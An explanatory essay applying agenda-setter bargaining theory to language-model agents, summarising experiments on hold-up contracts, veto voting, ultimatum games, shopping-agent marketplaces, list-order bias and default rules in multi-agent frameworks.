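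A manager can also look for bids one at a time and decide when to stop. In this version of the model, both he and the treasurer would rather have a new roof sooner. If he finds bids slowly, being picky would mean a long wait, so his proposals are good for her on average and she accepts even when she is uninformed. If he finds them quickly, he is tempted to wait for one that is especially good for him.

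In one of Ali, Mihm and Siga's examples, the treasurer again has a one-in-four chance of being informed, and the manager becomes twice as fast at finding bids. The manager's payoff falls by 44%, from 0.907 to 0.504, and the treasurer's falls by 35%, from 0.097 to 0.063. The new roof could come sooner, but she now refuses some of the proposals that she can't evaluate, and the resulting loss to both of them outweighs the gain from his speed. A deadline that might arrive at any moment could benefit them both by making waiting riskier for him. The effect of faster search depends on how fast he already is, and over a middle range of speeds, she gains while he loses.

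### Who loses from hidden information

Uncertainty about the responder's preferences weakens the setter most when she may want little or no change and expects him to keep making concessions. He may then have to give her the outcome she most prefers. If he makes a greedy final offer and she refuses it, both lose, but he can often avoid this by offering a menu of options or making a second offer.

A second offer wouldn't solve the treasurer's problem, because she would have just as much reason to distrust it. Her distrust comes from the manager's freedom to choose, so he gains by giving up some of that freedom or by helping her check his choice. The trap also arises only if he has enough options and his favourites are bad for her. In the roofing example, she accepts every bid she can't evaluate if he has no more than three to choose from, or if she is informed about two-thirds of the time or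 more.

A responder therefore benefits from learning to evaluate proposals, but revealing the most she would accept is usually a mistake. The setter would like to know that limit, and in the treasurer's case he would also benefit if she knew more about roofs.

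## Final offers between language-model agents

People often refuse a very low final offer. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents do the same, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the agents. The buyers made final offers of almost nothing, and the sellers accepted them.

### A cost the seller pays before the offer

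In one of their scenarios, an aquarium wants to buy a water-treatment unit. The standard unit is worth $10,000 to the aquarium, or $22,000 if the seller first spends $8,000 adapting it to the aquarium's tanks. Nobody else wants the unit in either form. Adapting it adds $12,000 of value for $8,000, so the two sides together gain $4,000.

But the seller has to decide whether to adapt the unit before there is a price. Suppose it spends the $8,000 to adapt it, and the aquarium then makes a final offer of $1,000. The seller loses $7,000 by accepting and $8,000 by refusing, so it accepts. A seller who foresees this doesn't adapt the unit. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The buyer is an agenda setter, and adapting the unit raises the buyer's gain from a deal without improving the seller's fallback payoff.

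A contract might help. Yao and colleagues compared five arrangements, four of them from an earlier experiment with people.

| Arrangement | What happens after the seller decides whether to adapt | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | Agent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer makes one final offer | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, but the rules mention $15,000 as a common price that binds nobody | No data | 0% |
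| Fixed price | The sale goes ahead at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option without renegotiation | The buyer may buy at $15,000; otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at $15,000 or make one final offer of its own | 67.2% | 0% |

In theory, a self-interested seller should adapt only under the option without renegotiation. The buyer will pay $15,000 for a unit worth $22,000 but not for one worth $10,000, so the seller earns $7,000 by adapting and nothing otherwise. If the buyer may renegotiate, it can let the option lapse and offer $1,000, just as it would without a contract. Under the fixed price, the seller gets $15,000 either way and has no reason to adapt, so the buyer should refuse to sign.

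If renegotiation is ruled out, the buyer does worse with the option than with no contract. Without a contract, it gets a $10,000 unit for almost nothing. With the option, it pays $15,000 for a $22,000 unit and gains only $7,000. A lower option price, such as $11,000, would solve this. The buyer would then gain $11,000 and the seller $3,000, so both would do better than without a contract.

The human figures come from an experiment with 960 participants in Hoppe and Schmitz's *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (2011). The renegotiable option raised the share of sellers who adapted from 41.5% to 67.2%, although the buyer was just as free to set the price. A general taste for fairness can't easily explain the increase, since it should have the same effect without a contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract price acts as a reference point. A seller who has signed a contract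 that mentions $15,000 may feel entitled to something close to that and reject offers far below it, and a buyer who expects this offers more. Bartling and Schmidt's *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (2012) also found that an initial contract affects how people renegotiate, even when their fallback payoffs stay the same.

The agents showed no such effect. Opus and Sol played 96 business scenarios under each arrangement, in three pairings, with prompts that told each agent to maximise its own firm's profit. Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the option that ruled out renegotiation, but in none of the 864 games with a reference price, a renegotiable option or no contract. An Opus seller with a renegotiable option explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." All 864 games ended in a sale, and in all but two the buyer offered nothing or the smallest positive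 price. No buyer signed the fixed-price contract.

Since no seller adapted in those games, Yao and colleagues asked buyers separately what they would offer for an adapted unit. Newly started buyer agents offered at most $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 to them. Opus buyers who had already begun a game of their own sometimes offered more. Their offers covered the $8,000 cost of adapting in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and in three of 64 with a renegotiable option, so the contract, if anything, made such offers rarer. On average, adapting raised the offer by less than $1,500 for either model.

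The researchers also told 768 seller agents that they had already adapted the unit and that the buyer was now offering $1,000 or half the cost of adapting. All of them accepted, even when a contract named a higher price. In separate games, Opus sellers sometimes refused an offer of zero, where refusing cost them nothing. When asked to decide without writing reasons, they refused 21 of 65 such offers under the renegotiable option but only two of 96 without a contract. This looks like a weak version of the human pattern, but a buyer could avoid such refusals by offering the smallest positive price.

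### Changing the prompt, the prices and the proposer

An instruction to maximise profit might produce textbook behaviour by itself. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that several earlier studies found that language models reject low offers in the ultimatum game unless the prompt explicitly tells them to act as pure maximisers. But when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit, the share of sellers who adapted stayed the same under every arrangement they tested.

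Half of the prompts in that test still described the payoffs as profit, so the researchers wrote a plain-language version without payoff formulas, and in one condition they removed any mention of profit. They also tried leaving out the sentence that described the deal as one-off, asking only for actions, and having the agents move by calling software tools. They added a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and had Opus play against itself. Across all these variants, 5,194 sellers reached the decision without a binding option to protect them, and two adapted. One was a DeepSeek seller that expected the buyer to pay the full $22,000. The buyer offered $1,000, and the seller accepted and lost $7,000.

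This consistency is stronger evidence about the effect of wording than about the agents' motives, because even without the instruction, each agent acted as a firm's sales or procurement agent. That role alone may have suggested that it should care about profit.

The agents might also have learned from economics texts that an option protects an investment, without working out why. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that adapting no longer paid. In one case, raising the unit's value from $17,000 to $63,000 cost $30,000 and the option price was $21,000, so adapting would secure the sale but lose the seller $9,000. In other cases, the option price was so low that the buyer would take even the standard unit, or so high that the buyer would take neither unit. Of the 185 sellers that reached such a decision, 184 didn't adapt.

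The most informative change was letting the seller make the final offer. The table compares the results. Profits are in thousands of dollars, on the scale of the aquarium example.

| Who can make a final offer | Contract | Sellers who adapted | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | None | 0 of 192 | 0 to 1 | 9 to 10 |
| Buyer | Renegotiable option | 0 of 192 | 0 to 1 | 9 to 10 |
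| Neither | Option without renegotiation | 192 of 192 | 7 | 7 |
| Seller | None | 192 of 192 | 13 to 14 | 0 to 1 |
| Seller | Renegotiable option | 0 of 192 | 9 to 10 | 0 to 1 |

Without a contract, moving the proposal right to the seller reverses who profits and raises the total from 10 to 14. The total rises because the seller, who has to invest, can ask for nearly the whole value of an adapted unit and so has a strong incentive to adapt it. In the earlier division games, the proposal right mostly determined how a fixed sum was divided, but here it also determines how much there is to divide.

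The renegotiable option removes this benefit. It lets the buyer take an adapted unit for $15,000, which leaves the seller with $7,000 after costs. The buyer would never pay $15,000 for a standard unit, so the seller can leave the unit as it is, wait for the option to lapse and ask for $10,000. The option didn't help the seller when the buyer made the offer, and here it discourages the seller from adapting the unit.

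### A setter who overlooks a veto

The setter in the hold-up game has to satisfy only one other party, while Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, studied a setter who needs the votes of two others. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, each represented a group and had instructions to get it the best payoff. One representative publicly asked for a plan, another chose the only plan that would go to a vote, and then all three voted. A single no vote gave every group its fallback payoff.

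These were the options in one game.

| | P1 | P2 | P4 | P3 (fallback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter's group | 51 | 77 | 57 | 41 |
| Requesting group | 58 | 33 | 47 | 42 |
| Third group | 60 | 71 | 50 | 42 |
| Groups that gain | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The requesting party asked for P1, which was better than the fallback for all three groups. The setter proposed P2 instead. The requesting party would have lost nine points under P2, so it voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The setter got 41 points but could have had 57 by proposing P4.

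P2 would have been the right choice under majority rule, because the setter and the third party could have passed it by themselves, but it was bound to fail under unanimity. The setter had access to the voting rule and all the payoffs, but it proposed P2, the plan that would give its own group the highest payoff if it passed.

This happened in most of the 60 games. Each game had two plans that helped everyone and one that helped two groups but hurt the requesting party. In each game, Fuad Ali gave two copies of the setter the same payoffs, the same request and the same reminder that the plan needed three yes votes. Only one copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan.

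The setter reached a deal in 31 of the 60 games when it had the counts and in six when it did not, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (conservative 95% interval, 18.8 to 58.5). In 26 games, only the setter with the counts got a deal, and in one game, only the setter without them did. In an earlier set of 60 games, where only the setter with the counts had the reminder, deals rose from one to 37.

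The voters made no such mistakes. They never saw the counts, but they saw what their own group would get from the offer and from the fallback. In the final 60 pairs of games, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 that would have hurt it. In all 60 games, that party had asked for a plan that helped everyone, but a record of the votes alone would make it look like the obstacle to a deal.

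Even with the counts, the setter proposed a mutual gain about half the time, as it would have by picking one of the four plans at random. If it had put the requested plan to a vote, it would have proposed one every time. Its best choice was the mutual gain that gave its group more, like P4 in the example, but it chose that plan in only 14 of 60 games with the counts and in two without them. The counts couldn't help it choose between the two mutual gains, since both had a count of three.

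The model seems to have failed because it often didn't check how the others would vote, even though it could apparently read the table and compare payoffs for its own group. In a screening test, it picked the best plan for its group in 11 of 12 cases and voted correctly in all 12 cases where its vote was decisive. The results don't show whether the counts prompted it to check or whether it just learned to pick a plan with a three next to it.

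An earlier part of the same research compared voting rules, with GPT-4.1 in all three roles. It used 12 games with conflicting interests, each played with and without the other parties' messages. Each game had eight plans, exactly one of which helped everyone. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left a group worse off than its fallback. Under unanimity, only two of 24 passed, and both helped everyone. A veto therefore protected the weakest party, but in the other 22 cases everyone got the fallback even though a plan that would have helped everyone was available.

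The other two parties also overlooked the compromise. Under unanimity, they could make counteroffers before the final proposal, but none of the 24 they made was the compromise. Fuad Ali later returned to these 12 games with a prompt that gave the number of groups that would gain, repeated how many votes the plan needed, and instructed the setter to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses. The setter then proposed the compromise in nine games, compared with one under the standard instructions. There was no vote on these new proposals.

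Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, describe a similar gap in negotiations over several issues. When they told agents the other side's preferences, the agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but the informed side did not reliably get better deals. Agents often conceded something the other side valued without getting anything they valued in return. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual offers look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

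### Changing what a refusal pays

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, varied the value of the responder's fallback while keeping everything else the same, which neither main study did. The study used 12 open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In an ultimatum game over 100 points, a responder that refused an offer received either nothing or 40 points. Each model received the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points. When refusal gave 40 points, a responder that cared only about points should have refused every offer below 40.

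Only R1-Distill, a small copy of DeepSeek's R1 and the only model tested that had reasoning training, did this consistently. When refusing paid 40 points, it rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing paid 40. Two models became more willing to accept low offers when refusing paid more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Its limit was therefore near a third of the money rather than at 40, so it may have been following the human tendency to refuse less than about a third.

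An average rejection rate would hide these differences. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly every offer, even when rejecting left them with nothing. A researcher who saw only their many rejections in the game where rejecting gave them 40 might conclude that they were responding to the fallback.

These small models were also sensitive to the prompt in a way that Opus and Sol were not. In a prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose whether to cooperate, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points when Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions.

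In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied the parties' alternatives and time pressure in negotiations over the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People with the same limits typically settled at $230,000. Four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 negotiated against copies of themselves in versions of the negotiation where one side had a stronger or weaker position. The table gives the median price in thousands of dollars when the prompt also described the house and its neighbourhood.

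| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |

The price should be higher in the top two rows than in the bottom two. GPT-4.1-mini's prices differed slightly in that direction. GPT-4.1-nano always agreed on the seller's best price, and GPT-4o-mini always agreed on the buyer's. With o4-mini, the price was highest when the buyer was strong or the seller was weak.

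Some indifference to outside options can be rational in this setting, as it was for the electrician who could take her other work only by walking out. But time pressure should matter, and this argument can't explain why a strong buyer would pay more. The results also come from haggling over several rounds, so they don't show how these models would respond to a single final offer.

### Generous offers from older models

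Opus and Sol buyers offered as little as they could, but several earlier models gave away much more than they needed to. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma-7B, a small Google model, in both roles of the ultimatum game. It accepted nearly any positive offer as a responder, yet it offered 46% to 48% of the money on average as a proposer when the prompt gave the players a gender. If it had predicted its own behaviour as a responder and aimed only to maximise its own money, it would have offered far less.

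In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024. Groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player had private values for most of the colours, and everyone knew the range these values came from. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as four red chips for three blue ones, and the other two accepted or refused. If both accepted, one was picked at random to make the trade. If both refused, everyone kept their chips and the next player proposed.

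The proposer needed only one of the two other players to accept, so it could ask for favorable terms, but the models usually didn't. Their proposals earned them little and sometimes lost them money, and some offered as many as five chips for one. The other players, copies of the same model, readily accepted. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and their partners refused more often than the models did.

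GPT-4o groups still did about as well as human groups. In the version with three colours, they achieved 62% of the highest possible total gain, compared with 59% for people. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. A program that estimated the other players' values, then asked for as much as it could get, achieved 74% to 80% across the versions, despite many refusals. Letting the language models draft several proposals and choose among them didn't help much.

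Each group contained only one kind of player, so these totals are weak evidence of what a generous agent would earn against a greedy one. A trade that gives too much to another copy of the same model still counts towards the group's total. Against an opponent that asked for five chips and offered one, the same habit could leave the agent much worse off.

Newer models have moved in different directions. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Anthropic's models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, offered 40% to 50% of the sum in ultimatum games, while OpenAI's newest models in the test offered less. In cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. It rose across successive Google models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8%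 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 made generous offers and its Opus 5.5 offered next to nothing for an adapted unit, but the difference may come partly from how the models were tested. Most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, in which a generous offer can earn goodwill for later. His prompts also presented abstract games, whereas Opus 5.5 was buying something for a firm in a single deal. Only a test of both models on the same game could show how much of the difference comes from the model.

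### Why the two main results differ

Opus and Sol made nearly all the choices that theory predicts, while Qwen3-Next-80B usually proposed a plan that was certain to fail. Differences between the models probably explain part of this gap. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while the version of Qwen that Fuad Ali used answers directly. R1-Distill's success also suggests that reasoning helps an agent take account of a fallback, but it is only one small model, and o4-mini misjudged who was strong even though it also reasons.

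The tasks also differ in a way that favours the buyers in the hold-up game. A buyer there does best by offering as little as possible, so one that grabbed the most for itself without thinking about the seller would make the same offer as one that had predicted the seller's response. In Fuad Ali's games, the same greed leads to a veto. The near-zero offers therefore don't prove that Opus and Sol buyers would have avoided Qwen's mistake.

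The sellers' choices are better evidence of foresight, because a seller had to predict how the buyer would use its power before deciding whether to spend $8,000. When sellers could name the price, they asked for $21,000 or $22,000 for an adapted unit. Nothing in the prompt stopped them from asking for more, so they must have taken the buyer's limit into account.

The number of parties probably also matters. A seller in the hold-up game has to consider only one buyer, whose value for the unit is in the prompt. Qwen had to compare each plan with the fallback for two other groups and then discard the plan that gave its own group the most. Counting the groups that gained completed part of this task, and agreements became five times as common.

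Nobody has given Opus and Sol the three-party game or Qwen the hold-up game, so we can't yet separate the effects of the model, the number of parties and the task. Fuad Ali's main result comes from one model playing all three roles, and only under unanimity. A stronger setter might do much better with the same table, and might also use a majority rule to exploit the third party more reliably.

Both studies told the agents everyone's payoffs. In real procurement, a buyer usually has to guess the least a supplier would accept, and neither study tests how well an agent would balance a lower price against the risk of refusal. Both also ended after one final offer, with no free discussion. The nine models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* alternated offers. Yao and colleagues note that these models nearly always reached a deal but took longer than theory predicts, so good play in a single round may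 not carry over to several.

The contract that worked in the hold-up game also relied on a rule that made renegotiation impossible. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether two firms could bind their agents to such a rule. Once the seller has adapted the unit, the buyer has a reason to ask for a lower price, and the sellers in the study would have accepted one.

People may also respond differently to an agent's offer. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, surveyed 2,658 people in the UK and the US about what is appropriate when a language model divides money on someone's behalf. Respondents thought it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a human. These judgments concern hypothetical offers, but they suggest that a human supplier could be more likely than another agent to reject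 a buyer agent's $1,000 offer.

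## Who gets to propose in multi-agent AI systems

In the hold-up and three-party games, the experimenters decided which agent made the final offer. In most multi-agent software, nobody gives an agent that power deliberately. An agent gets to propose because it has a certain assigned role, takes the first turn, answers fastest, or controls the list the others choose from.

Often such an agent is only the first to propose. The others can make their own offers or wait for a better one, so the first proposer isn't an agenda setter. Impatience gives the first proposer a small advantage, as in the street market. A larger advantage usually comes from anchoring, where the first offer pulls later offers towards it, or from the other side's failure to look for other offers.

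### Roles and turn rules

Sarker and colleagues adapted a framework by Abdelnabi and colleagues for their five-party talks. In this framework, one party makes the final proposal. The others can make counterproposals first, but these aren't binding, so that party is an agenda setter, though it has to guess what the others will accept. Private thresholds determine whether the deal passes, so a party can't reject a poor deal out of resentment, as people do in the ultimatum game.

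In the newer version, the parties take turns for up to 15 rounds, so each drafts at most three deals. One party secretly wants the talks to fail, and in the main setting two others have instructions to hold out for good terms. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached a deal in 47% of these games and Grok 4.1 Fast agents in 41.5%, although every game had a deal that suited all four honest parties, who could pass it by themselves. The deals that passed took more than 12 rounds on average. When talks run this close to the deadline, a turn near the end is probably worth more than the first, but this is an inference from the setter model and not a result of the study.

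*AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta 2026) offers several turn rules for agents that plan a group trip. Turns can follow a fixed or random order, or the current speaker or a facilitator can choose who speaks next. If speakers choose, two agents could in principle keep passing the turn to each other and shut out a third. An optional setting prevents this by giving every agent one turn per cycle. These rules affect each agent's chances of proposing, and Kalandrakis's results suggest that those chances can affect the division more than the choice between majority and unanimity can.

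### The fastest offer in Magentic Marketplace

Speed can also decide who proposes first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents represent businesses. An assistant searches for businesses and messages them. A business can reply with an order proposal listing items and prices, which the assistant accepts by paying. Only businesses can make formal proposals, but no single business is an agenda setter, because the assistant can wait for offers from the others.

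The customers wanted one to three items from fictional Mexican restaurants or contractors, plus one or two extras such as outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the usual price to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. The assistants had instructions to find the cheapest business that met all the requirements.

The researchers tested two kinds of order. To test list position, they put three identical businesses in different places in the search results. Position made little difference to what GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose, but the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third business 57% to 67% of the time.

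With every model, assistants took the first proposal to arrive 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first one every time. The effect was weakest for GPT-4.1 with contractors, which took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The paper describes the overall effect as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality, although GPT-4.1's ratio in that case was only about 4.5.

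These rates don't measure how much better a late offer would have to be to win. If the offers are equally good, an assistant loses nothing by taking the first. Two other results from the same paper give some idea of how much it loses when a later offer is better, but they suggest different answers.

In one condition, each assistant received the three best-matching businesses without having to search. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result and beat a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. Taking the first suitable offer regardless of price would do about as well as that random choice, unless the cheap businesses happened to answer first. So these two models must have compared prices at some point, perhaps in the messages before the formal proposals.

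In another condition, the assistants ran their own searches and received between three and 100 results. They made worse choices when they received more results. In the larger restaurant market, going from three results to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor proposals early, and accepted them.

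A fast seller could exploit this habit. Suppose a meal usually costs $10 and is worth $20 to the customer. If the assistant waits for three offers, competition keeps the price near $10. If it pays for the first suitable meal that leaves the customer any gain, a business that knows this can answer first and charge $19.99. The assistant's fallback is the next restaurant's offer, but by not waiting for that offer, it gives the first restaurant an agenda setter's power. The experiment didn't test this, because the data set fixed each business's menu prices in advance.

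Nobody seems to have repeated the speed test on 2026 models. The closest later evidence concerns lists, where the agent sees all the options at once.

### Control of the list

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels and showed each set of options in two orders. Five models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, picked the option listed earlier 88% to 100% of the time. A platform that sets the order of the list therefore controls nearly everything these models book. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, passed the test for paying attention to the options. But the test was lenient, since it allowed a model to pick the earlier option up to 85% of the time, and one model that passed did so about 81% of the time.

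PriceBench tests whether a model compares two offers it already has. A model could do this well and still pay the first business that answers, so the results don't show that newer models have overcome the habit found in Magentic Marketplace.

Other studies find that list position strongly affects even capable models. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites the ACES benchmark, in which shopping agents based on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how large a price difference a marketing cue can offset, also reports a strong bias towards options listed first. In Magentic Marketplace, the assistants could question the businesses before choosing, which may be why list position had so little effect on the better models there.

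Someone who can only reorder the list is like the committee chairs who chose the order of known proposals. Someone who decides which options appear is closer to an agenda setter, because an agent can't book a hotel it never sees. This power depends on the reversion point. If the agent can easily search another site, the platform has to offer something about as good as what the agent would find there. If the agent works only on one platform, the reversion point is no booking.

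### Opening offers that the other side can answer

When two agents haggle, the first offer can affect the price even though the other agent can reject it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) tested this with AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets. Three older Gemini models bought a camera, and either the seller or the buyer named the first price. The table gives the average final price in dollars.

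| Buyer | Seller opens at 550 | Seller opens at 520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 444.6 | 432.1 | 422.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 470.2 | 455.4 | 434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 481.4 | 476.0 | 485.6 |

When the seller opened $30 higher, the buyers ended up paying $5 to $15 more. Opening the talks helped both Pro models, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it went first. An agent that opens with a weak offer may anchor the price against itself.

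Cosentino and colleagues found a similar pattern in car negotiations that each covered ten terms. In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side named. It depended only weakly on how much the buyer and seller cared about price, which should have mattered more. The researchers didn't assign the opening prices at random, so something else, such as an expensive set of extras, may have raised both the opening and final prices in some deals.

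In the supply-chain experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by contrast, it hardly mattered who proposed first. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second. The patience figures in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain, and the choice of first proposer accounted for almost none. The standard formula for alternating offers, which assumes that each side knows what the deal is worth to the other, predicts an average advantage of about eight percentage points for the first proposer across the four patience settings, compared with the 1.3 points observed.

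An agent's opening demand may matter more than whether it goes first. When the strongest models from three companies negotiated with each other, Gemini 3 Pro typically opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. It ended up with 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, the best result in both roles. The study reports that these high demands accompanied Gemini's success, so they may not have caused it.

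Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, studied a market where many offers can stand at once. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private limit, and every agent could see the best current bid and asking price. No agent could stop the others from proposing, but the first offer still affected traders on the opposite side, who had no need to match it.

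The effect was extreme with GPT-5.4. When a seller made the first offer, buyers almost always started by bidding exactly their own limits, which left them no profit if a seller accepted. Sellers did the same when a buyer made the first offer. A buyer with a limit of $2.50 could have bid $1.80 and raised the bid later. A buyer who bids the limit can still profit if the current asking price is lower, because the trade then happens at the asking price.

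GPT-5.4 mini partly reversed the pattern. In some runs, the first mover offered its own limit, and the second mover tried to make a profit. Whether going first helps or hurts therefore depends on the opposing model, even among one company's models.

### Speaking first in a group

The first speaker can influence the other agents working on a question even when the agents have no competing interests. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one. The three models took turns discussing a multiple-choice question for four rounds, then chose an answer by majority vote. The researchers changed only whether the stronger model spoke first or last.

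When the stronger agent spoke last, the group adopted its answer less often and got fewer questions right. This may be partly because it was outnumbered, since the two weaker agents had already spoken and had often agreed. A prompt that made the stronger agent less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved the group's accuracy.

In Kikuta's travel meetings, going first was a disadvantage if the agents wanted different things. He ran each meeting three times so that every agent spoke from every position. Position made no significant difference when the agents' wishes agreed, but when they partly or fully conflicted, the group accepted the first speaker's proposals less often than those of the second and third. The later speakers had seen what the others objected to and could adjust their plans. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others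 what they wanted.

The two studies measure different things. Members of a group looking for a correct answer may take the first speaker's reasoning as evidence. Agents voting on a trip have their own preferences, and when they dislike an early proposal, the next speaker mainly learns what to avoid.

Speaking first also gives away information. In *CalBench* (2026), agents schedule meetings while trying to keep their calendars private. The first speaker often anchors the talks by suggesting times or ruling them out before it knows how much the others will reveal. First speakers scored 4.71 on the benchmark's measure of excess privacy loss, against 3.78 for later speakers. Speaking first had much less effect on how well the schedule suited them.

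### Defaults written into software

A program that runs a discussion among agents needs a rule for what happens if they never agree. That rule sets the reversion point, even if the programmer wrote it only to stop the program from running forever.

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes a framework called MALLM in which agents discuss a question for three rounds, write their final answers and vote. After a tie, they discuss for another round and vote again. If there is still no winner at the round limit, the framework uses the first agent's answer.

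This rule favours the first agent whenever the agents have competing interests. Suppose three agents act for different clients and each votes for its own plan. Every vote is a tie, so the first agent's plan wins at the round limit. The other two could beat it by uniting behind one of their plans, but each would rather the other gave way. With only two agents, the first can always get its plan by voting for it, because the second can do no better than tie.

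The setter model also shows when the rule can hurt the first agent. Suppose three agents want budgets of $90,000, $50,000 and $20,000, and the first agent wants $90,000. Suppose also that one agent may put a last proposal to a majority vote before the default takes effect. If the agent that wants $20,000 has this right, it gets its ideal budget, because the median agent prefers $20,000 to $90,000. An extreme first answer wins if the talks end in deadlock, but it helps an opponent who has the last proposal. If the first agent wanted $50,000, no majority would vote to change the budget.

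Kaesberg designed MALLM for agents that answer test questions, where the rule does little more than give one answer extra weight. The rule would matter much more if a developer reused the code for agents that represent different people. MALLM's other procedures let a different agent decide the final answer. Under the consensus rule, the last agent to speak writes it once enough agents in a row have agreed. Under the judge rule, a new agent reads all the answers and writes its own.

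Kikuta's framework has an evolving default, since each itinerary that passes becomes the current plan. The meeting ends when every agent in turn says it is satisfied, or at a turn limit. In one meeting, the group kept rejecting proposals from an agent called Elena until another agent urged her to finish. She agreed to a plan she later scored 3 out of 10. She could have prolonged the meeting by refusing, but the current plan would still have stood at the turn limit.

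The framework's tie-break helps the newest proposer. Under one of its voting rules, each agent scores the new plan, and that plan replaces the current one if its lowest score is at least as high as the current plan's lowest score. If three agents score the current plan 8, 6 and 4, the first could replace it with a plan that they score 10, 4 and 4. The new plan passes because the lowest score is still 4, even though the second agent loses two points.

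The table compares these rules with the defaults in three of the experiments above.

| Setting | What happens without agreement in time | Who benefits from delay |
|---|---|---|
| MALLM, by vote | The first agent's answer counts | The first agent |
| Travel meeting | The last plan that passed stands; if none passed, there is no plan | Anyone who likes the current plan |
| Five-party talks | Each party gets its private threshold value | The hidden saboteur, whose threshold is higher than any deal could pay |
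| Supply contract | Both sides get zero after ten rounds | The agent that proposes in round ten |
| Market with many traders | A trader without a deal earns nothing that round | Nobody directly |

The supply-chain agents rarely got near round ten, because they needed only about three rounds on average.

### An assistant that submits one plan

Many people will encounter this kind of proposer as an assistant that drafts a single plan and asks for approval. None of the experiments above tests this case, so what follows is an inference from the setter model.

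Suppose a traveller would like to spend $500 on a weekend away, and her assistant tends to choose expensive hotels. If she says no, she has to plan the trip herself, which she dislikes as much as overspending by $200, so she will approve any plan that costs up to $700. If it is Friday afternoon and saying no means staying at home, which she would mind as much as overspending by $400, she will approve up to $900. Her limit rises because the reversion point is worse, not because the assistant has become more persuasive.

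An assistant can skew the choice without being told to. Kireyev found that, given the same hotel choices and no instruction to prefer cheap or expensive rooms, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. A company that earns a commission could also skew the choice on purpose.

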